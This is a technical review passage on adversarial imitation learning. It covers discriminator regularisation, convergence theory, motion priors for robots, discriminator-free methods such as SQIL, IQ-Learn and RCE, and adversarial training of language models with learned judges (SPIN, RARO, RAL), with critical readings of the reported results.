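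Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall, but gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse. Dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning, though Orsini and colleagues had not seen them used in adversarial imitation before. Both needed unusually strong settings, and the best dropout rates removed 50% of the inputs and 75% of the hidden units. Regularisers hardly mattered on the four easiest tasks, so testing a new one only on those tasks shows little about how well it works.

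Without a regulariser that acts inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was one millionth, between 100 and 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Slow learning may have acted as a regulariser in those runs. The best discriminators were also small, with a single hidden layer.

Whether to rescale every input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement-learning algorithm. Rescaling greatly improved performance on some tasks and harmed it on others, and in some environments it interacted strongly with the regulariser. Slope limits depend on the units of the inputs, which rescaling changes, and this may explain part of the interaction.

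Human demonstrations changed several of the conclusions. The log-ratio was the best reward with demonstrations from trained policies and absorbing states switched on, but −log(1 − D) was better with human demonstrations. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularisation also worked better with human data, which suggests that a discriminator can memorise a person's quirks more easily than a trained policy's. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states usually helped with demonstrations from trained policies but hurt with human ones.

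Orsini and colleagues suspect that −log(1 − D) did better because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, which matters when the policy can't match the expert exactly. An exact match was impossible here because people stopped when they considered the task finished, while the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps. Because of this mismatch, and because only two tasks had human data, it is hard to say which reward is better for human demonstrations in general. But the results weaken the evidence from experiments that used a trained policy as the expert, including the main tests of GAIL and AIRL.

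### What theory says about convergence

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) uses control theory to study whether GAIL can converge to the desired state, where the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator D outputs 1/2 everywhere. It treats training as a system of differential equations, the limit of very small gradient steps. At the desired state the discriminator stops changing, but an entropy bonus in the objective would keep changing the policy by rewarding more random behaviour. GAIL with this bonus therefore can't converge to the expert's policy, even with unlimited data and perfectly flexible networks. Without the bonus, the desired state is an equilibrium.

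Their remedy adds a correction to each player's update. The discriminator's correction pulls D towards 1/2, and the policy's cancels the push from the entropy bonus. They prove that the corrected system converges if it starts close enough to the desired state, but only for episodes cut down to a single step, where today's action can't change tomorrow's state. The policy's correction also requires the expert's action probabilities, which are what the algorithm is trying to learn. The practical version therefore corrects only the discriminator, by subtracting

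(k/2)(D − 1/2)²

from its objective for every sample, and has no convergence guarantee even for one step.

This term plays the same role as y²/2 in the mug game, and it weakens the reward in the same way. In the two-state example, the log-ratio for holding the mug was −1.79. With k = 1 it becomes −1.45, and with k = 10, −0.43.

Luo and colleagues added the penalty to DAC and trained on five simulated bodies with four demonstrations each. The swings in the return shrank more than threefold on Walker and about tenfold on Ant, and training on Hopper converged five times as fast. At the end of training, the Wasserstein distance between the policy's states and the expert's was less than half as large with the penalty as without it on all five bodies. With ordinary GAIL on Ant, the penalty raised the average return from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with 2,408 for the expert, and cut the standard deviation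 from 187 to 21.

Damping is a more likely explanation for these gains than the theorem about entropy. DAC normally trains its policy with an algorithm that has no entropy bonus, and Ho and Ermon rarely used one either.

According to Luo and colleagues, earlier proofs show that GAIL converges to a stationary point, which may not be the expert's policy. Proofs that it converges to the expert's policy assumed linear environments, independent samples or a strongly concave objective. Other work bounds how many demonstrations and practice episodes an algorithm needs. It began with linear models and environments small enough to list every state, as in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (2021). *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) extends the theory to algorithms that reuse old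 experience.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, proved the first such bound that allows for general function classes, including neural networks. Their algorithm, OPT-AIL, fits the reward to all past behaviour at once and trains the policy with a bonus for exploration. The proof makes four assumptions:

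- The true reward is one of the functions the reward model can represent.
- The value model can represent the best possible future return under every candidate reward.
- The value model can also represent the result of updating any of its own estimates by one step.
- The environment is not too hard to explore, as measured by a number d.

For episodes of H steps and an allowed shortfall of ε in return, the number of demonstrations grows as H²/ε² and the number of practice episodes as H⁴d/ε². With 100 steps and a shortfall of 1, which is 1% of the largest possible return, these factors are 10,000 for demonstrations and 100 million times d for practice episodes, before multiplying by terms for the size of the function classes. GAIL often succeeds with four demonstrations, so the bound is far too loose to explain its success. The bound also includes any remaining optimisation error, for which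 nobody has a general bound for neural networks. Xu and colleagues' practical version, which uses ordinary gradient steps and a gradient penalty, matched or beat earlier methods on eight simulated tasks.

These bounds don't rule out cycling, because they apply to a policy drawn at random from all those seen during training, not to the last one. Over one full circle of the mug game, the mug is rarely at the centre, but its average position is within 0.001 centimetres of it. A random draw from these policies therefore has almost exactly the expert's average score under any linear reward. A richer class of rewards, such as one that includes squared distance, would distinguish these policies from the expert's.

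Newer work gives better rates in particular conditions. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) learn a model of the environment and prove bounds that shrink as the return becomes less variable. They also prove that, when demonstrations are few, no algorithm can succeed with much less practice than theirs in the worst case.

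Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, penalise the squared reward on expert and policy samples and keep the policy close to a reference policy. Their error falls in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, for K practice episodes and N demonstrations. Reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as much data, compared with a hundred times under Xu and colleagues' bound. The squared penalty is another term like y²/2, so the kind of term that damps cycles can also reduce the data needed. But this error includes the penalties, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their rates don't carry over directly to the ordinary gap between policy and expert, because the penalties also bias the solution.

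### Adversarial motion priors

One of the most widely used stabilised versions of adversarial imitation comes from computer animation. In *AMP: Adversarial Motion Priors for Stylized Physics-Based Character Control* (2021), Peng, Ma and colleagues trained simulated characters to perform tasks in the style of recorded motion. The discriminator takes two consecutive states as input and no actions, so the demonstrations can be motion-capture clips.

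It trains with squared errors instead of the usual log loss. Its score d should be 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the policy's motion, and the style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²).

This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so no single transition can dominate an update. If p and q are the frequencies of a transition in the recordings and in the policy's behaviour, the best score is d = (p − q)/(p + q). A policy that matches the recordings therefore gets d = 0 and a constant style reward of 0.75.

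The method adds a hand-written task reward, such as one for walking towards a target, to the style reward with a fixed weight. The task reward keeps guiding the policy when the style reward is flat, and it means the discriminator doesn't have to define the task. The method also uses a gradient penalty on the recorded samples and a replay buffer for the discriminator. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the gradient penalty was the most important component. Without it, performance fluctuated widely and the finished motions had visible flaws. Even with these measures, the policy tends to collapse to imitating only a few clips when the collection is large.

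Escontrela, Peng and colleagues applied the method to a real four-legged robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022). A few seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd replaced a long list of hand-tuned reward terms for natural movement, and the robot learned energy-efficient gaits that changed with its speed.

Ma, Meng and colleagues designed *StyleLoco* (2025) to address the instability and limited agility of adversarial imitation from motion capture alone. They keep the adversarial style reward, but first train a teacher policy for agile walking with hand-written rewards. A second policy then learns from two discriminators, one that compares it with the teacher and one that compares it with human motion. They report natural walking over a wide range of commanded speeds on a real humanoid robot.

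In *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (2025), Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues give the discriminator the difference between a simulated character's pose and the matching frame of a recording. The only positive example is then a difference of zero, like the single correct position in the mug game. Because the character has to follow a particular clip frame by frame, it can't earn a high reward by repeating an easier one.

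All these systems receive a task reward, a teacher or a reference frame in addition to the recorded style. Their success is good evidence that a regularised discriminator can shape how a robot moves, but weaker evidence that it can teach the robot what to do.

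## Methods that do without a trained discriminator

Several methods remove the discriminator to avoid the instability of adversarial training. They still need some way to lower the value of behaviour that the policy overproduces, which GAIL does with negative examples.

### Fixed labels in place of a classifier

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) keeps the policy's samples as negatives but fixes the reward at 1 for every demonstrated transition and 0 for every transition from the policy. It puts both kinds in a replay buffer and runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on batches with equal numbers of each.

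The labels are fixed, but an action's average reward changes with the policy. If a state-action pair has frequency p in the demonstrations and q in the policy's samples, its average label is p/(p + q), which is also the output of the best possible discriminator. With the novice's behaviour as negatives, lowering the mug and resting it on the coaster earn 0.6 on average and holding it earns 0.14. Once the policy matches the expert, every action averages 0.5, so SQIL has the same problem with false negatives as GAIL. Reddy and colleagues found this harmless if training stops when the loss reaches its minimum. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) object in *IQ-Learn* that the reward for a pair depends on which source supplied the sample. SQIL therefore has no unique point to converge to and can become unstable near the end of training.

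Unlike behavioural cloning, SQIL also teaches the policy to return to the demonstrations after a mistake. Suppose a demonstrated state has a value of 5 and the discount factor is 0.8. A state one step away then has a value of 4, even though moving back earns no reward, and a state two steps away has a value of 3.2.

An experiment on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game, tested where the zero-reward samples should come from. The agent started either where the demonstrations started or in a position that never appeared in them. The table gives each method's best success rate over 100 consecutive training episodes, averaged over five runs.

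| Method | New start | Demonstrated start |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL, samples from the policy | 89% | 88% |
| SQIL, samples from a random policy | 47% | 82% |
| SQIL, demonstrations only | 12% | 87% |
| GAIL | 67% | 93% |
| Behavioural cloning | 7% | 93% |

From the new start, replacing the policy's samples with random ones nearly halved the success rate. This is a cleaner test of policy negatives than the comparison between VICE and a frozen classifier, because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. It still mixes two effects, because the value function also learns where actions lead from the policy's samples.

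The comparisons with GAIL are less informative. In a car-racing game with camera images, SQIL matched the expert's score of 704, while GAIL scored −66. Random actions scored −68 and cloning 698, so Reddy and colleagues' own implementation of GAIL had learned nothing on a task that cloning could solve. On three Atari games, SQIL beat a version of GAIL with absorbing states, but a version without them did better than SQIL on Breakout and about as well on Space Invaders. On the simulated HalfCheetah and Humanoid tasks, SQIL and GAIL performed about equally, but SQIL's scores came from its best ten consecutive training episodes and GAIL's from an earlier publication.

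SQIL's fixed labels don't stop the value network from using irrelevant cues such as lighting, and a similar fixed rule failed for this reason in Żołna and colleagues' block-lifting task. SQIL also doesn't recover a reward, and Reddy and colleagues don't prove that it matches the expert's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations.

### Reward and policy in one function

IQ-Learn, the method of Garg and colleagues, trains a single function that determines both the policy and the reward. This *soft Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected future reward plus entropy after taking action a in state s. It gives each state the value

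V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over all actions,

and the best policy chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, subtraction recovers the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s')].

In the two-state mug example, AIRL's state-only reward was 0 in the gripper and 1.66 on the coaster. The corresponding Q-values are 6.64 for lowering and 5.54 for holding, and the state values are 6.93 in the gripper and 8.30 on the coaster. The probability of lowering is then exp(6.64 − 6.93), or 3/4, and the reward for lowering is 6.64 − 0.8 × 8.30, or 0.

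IQ-Learn chooses Q to maximise

E_expert[φ(r(s, a))] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)],

where r is the formula above, s₀ is the starting state and φ is a concave function that keeps the reward from growing without limit. E_expert is an average over the expert's occupancy shares. For their main experiments, Garg and colleagues use φ(r) = r − r²/(4α), with a constant α.

The objective no longer includes the policy's samples because (1 − γ)V(s₀) already equals the average reward plus entropy of the policy that Q defines. In the mug example, this is 0.2 × 6.93 = 1.39, of which 1.25 is reward and 0.14 is entropy. Lowering V(s₀) therefore has the same effect as lowering the reward of policy samples in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. With a table of Q-values, the objective has a single peak instead of a saddle point, so exact gradient ascent can't circle as the updates of two competing players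 can. Self-play fine-tuning later built the discriminator into a language model in a related way.

In practice, IQ-Learn still uses the policy's samples. Training V only at starting states caused overfitting, so Garg and colleagues replace (1 − γ)V(s₀) with the average of V(s) − γV(s') over recorded transitions. The two are equal on average for any policy's behaviour because the intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Half of the transitions come from the policy's replay buffer and half from the demonstrations, and none needs a label. An offline version uses only the demonstrations. With continuous actions, IQ-Learn also needs a separate policy network, and the guarantee of a single peak doesn't extend to neural networks.

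The next table compares average returns on five simulated bodies. The figures after ± show the spread across runs.

| Task | GAIL, 1 demo | DAC, 1 demo | IQ-Learn, 1 demo | GAIL, 10 demos | IQ-Learn, 10 demos | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,546 | 3,322 ± 510 | 3,529 ± 15 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 5,077 | 4,280 ± 1,002 | 5,154 ± 82 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 5,134 | 4,417 ± 420 | 5,212 ± 85 | 5,274 |
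| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 4,363 | 3,997 ± 312 | 4,683 ± 67 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 5,227 | 372 ± 51 | 5,288 ± 73 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn came close to expert performance with every body tested. Its results varied much less than GAIL's, except on Humanoid, where GAIL failed consistently. On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn converged in about 300,000 steps, while GAIL still played almost at random after a million.

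The adversarial baselines look too weak to establish how large IQ-Learn's advantage is. With ten demonstrations on Humanoid, GAIL scored 372 and behavioural cloning scored 2,057. Ho and Ermon's GAIL had performed about as well as its expert on Humanoid with 80 short demonstrations, which held about 4,000 state-action pairs in total. Ten full recordings of 1,000 steps would contain 10,000. DAC also did worse than GAIL on Ant, the reverse of what Kostrikov and colleagues found. Garg and colleagues adjusted IQ-Learn's learning rate and entropy weight to the task but ran GAIL from a standard software library. Orsini and colleagues warn that such details can make it extremely difficult to tell whether a new algorithm caused an improvement. A version of IQ-Learn based on the Wasserstein distance was harder to stabilise on complex tasks.

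### What the recovered reward contains

Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between IQ-Learn's recovered reward and the true reward over whole episodes on Hopper, compared with 0.90 for GAIL's learned reward. Hopper episodes end when the body falls, so even a constant positive reward would correlate with the true return. On HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, IQ-Learn's correlation was 0.86, and on the Atari game Pong it was 0.67.

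The theory gives another reason for caution. With the φ above, the best reward for a given policy is

r = 2α(1 − q/p),

where p and q are the expert's and the policy's occupancy shares. This is zero wherever the policy matches the expert, just like GAIL's log-ratio. IQ-Learn's reward remains informative only because the entropy bonus keeps the policy slightly more random than the expert.

For the mug with α = 1/2 and a full entropy bonus, the solution is a policy that lowers the mug 61% of the time instead of 75%. The reward is −0.80 for holding and 0.05 each for lowering and resting. With an entropy weight of 0.01, which worked well in the experiments on simulated bodies, the policy lowers the mug almost 75% of the time and the penalty for holding shrinks to about 0.01. This reward discourages holding, which the entropy bonus would otherwise encourage, but it doesn't identify the coaster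 as the goal.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere. They also derive a state-only version, which needs no expert actions. On Hopper it scored 2,507 with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten.

### Predicting success instead of recognising it

Often the only examples are of finished outcomes, such as pictures of the mug on the coaster. VICE trains a discriminator on such pictures and then trains a policy on the discriminator's output. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) merges these two stages. Its method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), still trains a classifier, but the classifier predicts whether an action will lead to success later, so the policy can choose actions by their classifier scores.

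If C(s, a) is the classifier's output, its odds C/(1 − C) estimate the discounted probability of future success. Training maximises

(1 − γ)E_success[log C] + E_policy[γw log C + log(1 − C)],

where w is the classifier's own odds at the next step. The success examples count as positives. A transition from the policy counts as a negative with weight 1 and as a positive with weight γw, so its target is γw/(1 + γw).

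Suppose the mug is in the novice's gripper, and success means having it on the coaster. The coaster state has odds of 1. Lowering the mug puts it there one step later, so that action has odds of 0.8. Holding the mug gives the novice another chance to lower it, and that action has odds of 0.4. RCE can thus give partial credit to a policy sample that leads towards success, whereas an ordinary discriminator labels that sample as negative.

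Success examples alone can't determine these probabilities, because a picture may be common among them either because it shows a likely success or just because people often visit that place. RCE assumes that the person who supplied the examples visited each state as often as it appears in the replay buffer. A successful state's score therefore falls when the policy visits it often, as it would with VICE. In a navigation test with two groups of successful states, an agent trained on fixed, evenly spread data went to the nearer group, while an agent trained on fresh data from the policy visited both.

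Eysenbach and colleagues compared RCE with VICE, DAC, SQIL and two methods based on the positive-unlabelled loss. The seven tasks used a simulated robot arm or hand, with 200 success examples each and no demonstrations. In learning curves averaged over five runs, RCE did best on every task. It learned to move an object between bins and to hammer a nail, two tasks on which no other method made progress. SQIL was the strongest of the other methods but made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

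Eysenbach and colleagues treat VICE and AIRL as the same algorithm and used a single baseline for both. They built it from DAC's code by removing the absorbing state and the gradient penalty, a regulariser that often matters on hard tasks. Their SQIL baseline lacked RCE's multi-step value estimates, which substantially improved RCE on pushing and drawer opening. For the bin task, they also changed how RCE combined its two classifiers after finding that the predictions were too low. All the baselines could solve a simple reaching task, so they weren't completely broken. The experiment supports predicting future success from outcome examples, but the size of RCE's lead over the baselines partly reflects these choices.

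RCE can't replace GAIL when full demonstrations are available. It performed poorly when Eysenbach and colleagues gave it states from throughout expert demonstrations, because it treats every positive as a finished success. In principle, one can recover a reward from RCE by subtracting γ times the next step's odds from the current odds. But the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated, so errors in both odds would carry over to the reward.

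### Rewards from expert data alone

Other methods fix the reward function before the policy takes its first action. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (2020), or PWIL, approximates the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrations by greedy matching. It matches each step of an episode to the nearest unused demonstrated step and gives a higher reward for a shorter distance.

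Suppose a demonstration moves the mug towards the coaster, and the mug is 30, 20, 10 and 0 centimetres away at successive steps. A policy that puts it at 31, 21, 11 and 1 has a matching distance of 1 centimetre at each step. A policy that keeps it at 30 matches the first step perfectly, but then has to match 20, 10 and 0, at distances of 10, 20 and 30. A policy can use each demonstrated step only once, so it can't keep earning reward by repeating one good position. This rule partly replaces the negative examples used in GAIL.

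PWIL needs a suitable measure of distance instead of a discriminator. Physical distance can be misleading, because a mug held 1 centimetre above the coaster is close to the goal although the task is unfinished. For camera images, the distance has to come from a learned model, which the PWIL paper tests only as a proof of concept on a door-opening task. The reward also depends on which demonstrated steps the episode has already used, so it isn't a function of state alone and another robot couldn't easily reuse it.

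According to *Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning* (2022), PWIL is more stable than adversarial methods and performs strongly on humanoid locomotion with a single demonstration. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) found that on Hopper, PWIL's reward was still distributed differently for the trained policy and the expert, so the policy had not completely matched the expert. Planning with the same reward while acting improved the agent's performance when the motors or the environment were noisy.

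Another approach fits a probability model p to the expert's states and uses log p as the reward. An *energy-based model* learns log p up to a constant, as would a classifier trained with unlimited uniform negatives. The log-ratio reward, log p − log q, also includes the policy's own state density q, which lowers the reward for states that the policy visits too often. Without that term, if a recorded walk includes a long pause, standing still may have the highest density, and a policy can maximise its reward by never moving. An ordinary entropy bonus doesn't fully prevent this because it encourages varied actions rather than varied states.

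Eysenbach and colleagues point out a related bias when the data consists of successes. If people put the mug on the left coaster nine times as often as on the right one, the log-density is 2.2 higher for the left, even if both count equally as success. Comparing the successes with everything else those people did would remove this difference.

A fixed distance has a known value even far from the demonstrations, although the reward there may be too close to zero to guide the policy. A neural network's energy in that region is a guess, which is the coverage problem again. *Diffusion models* and other noise-conditioned models reduce this problem by adding random noise to the demonstrations and learning the density of the noisy data. Suppose the demonstrated mug position is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Almost no training samples then lie more than 10 centimetres away.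 With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, about a third do, but the correct log-density is only 0.005 lower at 1 centimetre off-centre than at the centre.

If the reward is learned at several noise levels, a policy can start with the widest and move to narrower ones as it improves, which is called annealing. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) uses such rewards to imitate an expert from observations without actions. But random noise changes every variable at once, so it rarely produces a coherent failure, such as an arm in the right final pose with the mug still at its starting point. If the model scores such a state too highly, the policy's visits to it won't correct the score. Adversarial motion priors do correct such errors, but they require training a discriminator alongside the policy.

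## Language models trained against a judge that learns with them

Adversarial imitation can be applied to language models with little change to its formulas. The prompt is the state, and the model's whole answer is the action. Reference answers from people or a stronger model are the positive examples, and the model's own answers to the same prompts are the negatives. The discriminator, or *judge*, is usually a language model too. It takes a prompt and an answer and estimates whether the answer is a reference.

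An episode is now one action with one reward, so the policy can't gain by prolonging the episode or ending it early. But a 2,000-token solution gets only a single number, which doesn't show which tokens helped. Errors still accumulate with *supervised fine-tuning*, the language-model version of behavioural cloning, because the trained model has to continue its own text, as Cai and colleagues point out.

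Recent systems train the policy with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers score 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.4, so training makes the first answer more probable and the last less probable. The usual version also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation. Only differences within a group matter, so training is unaffected if the judge scores every answer too low by the same amount.

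### TextGAIL and self-play fine-tuning

Wu, Li and Yu applied GAIL to text in 2021 with TextGAIL and evaluated the quality and diversity of the generated text. TextGAIL also trained the policy directly on the expert's text. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* observes that doing this for a model that reasons before it answers would require reference reasoning as well as reference answers.

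Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no separate judge. Its negatives are answers from the previous version of the model. Zeng and colleagues explain how the new version doubles as the discriminator, with the score

f(y) = β log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)),

where β controls how far the model moves in one round. For a reference answer y and an old answer y' to the same prompt, training minimises log(1 + exp(f(y') − f(y))). This raises the new model's probability of the reference, relative to the old model, and lowers that of the old answer.

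Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The expert gives A 80% of the time, and the old model gives it 50% of the time. A pair with A as the reference and B as the old answer occurs with probability 0.4, and the reverse with probability 0.1. The loss is smallest when f(A) − f(B) is log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39. An ordinary discriminator would learn the same difference, because it scores each answer by the log of its expert frequency divided by its old-model frequency. With β = 1, the new model gives A 80% of the time, like the expert. With β = 2, A's share rises more slowly, to 67%, 74% and 77% over the first three rounds. Once the old model matches the expert, both kinds of pair are equally common and the model stops changing.

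SPIN's negatives stay fixed during each round, so they become out of date as the model improves. Its formula also requires the probability of the reference answer, which is a more serious limitation. For a reasoning model, computing that probability means summing over the enormous number of reasoning traces that could lead to the answer, which Cai and colleagues note is impractical. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum. The model samples a reasoning trace and an answer, a learned reward scores the answer, and training adjusts the probability of both the trace and the answer.

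### RARO: one model as policy and judge

Cai and colleagues call their method relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO). It uses one language model as both policy and judge. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and then answers it. As the judge, it receives the question with the expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and then either labels one as the expert's or outputs a tie. Each batch mixes policy and judge outputs, and one GRPO update trains the model on both.

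Judging one answer at a time made training unstable. When the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, such a judge can only guess, so equally good answers receive 0 or 1 at random. Letting the judge compare two answers and declare a tie gives equally good answers the same reward. On the mathematical tasks, the judge receives 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so a tie has the higher expected reward when the judge is less than 55% sure. The policy receives 1 if the judge picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

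If the policy's answer to a maths problem is identical to the expert's, the best verdict is a tie, which earns the policy 0.6. A wrong answer earns 0.2 on average if the judge detects the error 80% of the time and never declares a tie. But if the judge misses the error more than 60% of the time, the wrong answer earns more than a correct answer that ties. The exact tie reward mattered little in practice. Lowering the policy's tie reward from 0.6 to 0.2 reduced validation accuracy from 42.0% to 40.8% at the smallest model size.

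The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the Countdown task, the model had to combine four whole numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 general maths problems with known answers. For the poetry task, GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each of about 40,000 published poems, and the original poem served as the reference. GPT-5 also compared each model's poems with the originals.

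The table gives accuracy for the maths tasks and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem. Iterative preference training, a close relative of SPIN, ran for three rounds, and the table uses its best round. The likelihood reward is higher for reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
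|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 35.7% | 39.0% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Iterative preference training | 40.4% | 33.0% | 34.2% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2% | 37.7% | 43.1% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 49.1% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifiable reward | 57.7% | 50.9% | 55.8% | 66.2% | Not possible |

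On Countdown, RARO came within 3.3 percentage points of training with an exact checker. This task suits a learned judge because evaluating an expression is much easier than finding one. On DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem, RARO trailed verifiable reward by 6.7 to 9.6 points. At each model size, it achieved 55% to 61% of the improvement from verifiable reward. The gap didn't shrink steadily with size, so these results give little reason to expect larger models alone to close it.

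Supervised fine-tuning is a weak competitor here because the references contain answers without reasoning. A model that copies them learns to answer immediately, and its Countdown accuracy stayed at 40.7% regardless of its token budget. RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, although training had capped the budget at 2,048. The model used the extra tokens to search for a solution. In one published example, it made 19 failed attempts, including one where it wrongly labelled a result of 36 "too low", before reaching 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24.

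After training, the judge can also choose among several answers. A knockout tournament among 16 answers per problem raised the 7B model's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. In poetry, the 7B model's win rate stayed at 25.0% with a tournament, so the judge was apparently not very good at picking the poems GPT-5 would prefer. The policy's and judge's rewards also oscillated during poetry training. The fourfold gain over supervised fine-tuning is still large, but it is based only on GPT-5's comparisons.

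Cai and colleagues then removed one component at a time on DeepMath at 1.5B.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and judge | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| One answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Judge doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Normally, half of the judge's pairs come from a buffer of all the policy's past answers. Without the buffer, the judge's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, as the policy cycled through tricks that the judge no longer detected. The judge eventually output only ties, and learning stopped. The final accuracy was about the same as with supervised fine-tuning. A judge that didn't reason also collapsed into constant ties.

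Cai and colleagues conclude that every component is essential, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The limited number of test questions alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 1.9-point drop from using separate models could easily be chance. The drop without replay is about three times as large, and the training curves support it.

Even with the full method, the judge output a tie for about 70% of pairs. The policy solves only 41% of the test problems. If its accuracy was similar during training, at least 29% of all pairs were ties in which the policy's answer was wrong but received the same reward as a correct one. This may explain part of the gap between this method and training with verifiable reward.

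A RARO training step took 15% longer than one with verifiable reward on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the judge has to learn to recognise expert answers before its verdicts are useful.

### RAL: a separate judge as the only reward

Reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), introduced by Bou and colleagues in 2026, trains a separate judge that can be much larger than the policy. The judge receives the prompt and one final answer, without the reasoning, and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The policy's only reward is D, the probability the judge assigns to A. An answer in the wrong format gets zero reward and never reaches the judge, which also prevents stray reasoning from revealing that the answer was generated.

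GAIL and AIRL use logarithms of D, but RAL uses D itself because that was more stable in practice. D stays between 0 and 1, whereas a log-ratio can become arbitrarily negative when D is close to 0. GRPO also penalises the policy for moving too far from the original model.

RAL uses an *update gate* to stop the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy. The gate tracks a moving average of the judge's accuracy on the latest answers, measured before each update. When the average exceeds a threshold, usually 75%, the judge skips its update while the policy keeps training. After 50 skipped updates in a row, the judge updates anyway. For multiplication, the threshold was 90% and the limit was 20 skipped updates.

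Bou and colleagues added two more measures for their hardest experiment, which involved grant proposals. First, they kept 512,000 answers from the last 500 batches in a replay buffer and drew a third of each judge batch from it. Second, they computed rewards with a running average of the judge in training. At each update, the averaged judge kept 99.5% of its old weights and took 0.5% from the new ones. After a sudden change in the trained judge, the averaged judge would need about 138 updates to move halfway to the new weights, so the policy's reward changed gradually.

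### Three tasks with a hidden answer key

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks where they could measure correctness but did not use it in training. The policies were Qwen3 models of different sizes. The 0.6-billion-parameter model multiplied two four-digit numbers. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did Countdown-Code, in which it wrote an arithmetic expression into a small program to reach a target number. The 8-billion-parameter model converted SMILES strings, a text notation for molecules, into chemical formulas.

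| Method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES-to-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifiable reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifiable reward × judge's score | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge as large as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |

The scores are accuracies, except for Countdown-Code, where a valid but wrong submission earns 0.2. If every submission was valid, a score of 0.878 means the model solved about 85% of the problems.

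With a large enough judge, RAL matched verifiable reward on the first two tasks. Its small leads aren't reliable. On test sets of 800 problems each, its lead in multiplication was about nine problems, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap on both tasks. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the baselines and reported each run's best result on the test problems, which favours runs with more chances to reach a high score.

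RAL's lead over verifiable reward on SMILES-to-formula is too large to be explained by which test problems happened to be chosen. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge helps when the verifier gives every answer in a group the same reward. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time. The verifier then gives every attempt zero, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO, but the judge can still score one wrong formula above another. Consistent with this, they found useful differences in reward in substantially more groups under RAL.

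In the same column, multiplying the verifier's reward by the judge's score raised accuracy from 0.679 to 0.776. In theory, this should train the policy almost identically to using the verifier's reward alone. A group of eight wrong answers still gets all zeros. Correct answers to the same problem should get nearly the same score from the judge, and GRPO removes that common factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The ten-point difference may reflect variation between training runs, or the judge's preference for a particular way of writing formulas. If it reflects variation between runs, RAL's 14-point lead is less impressive.

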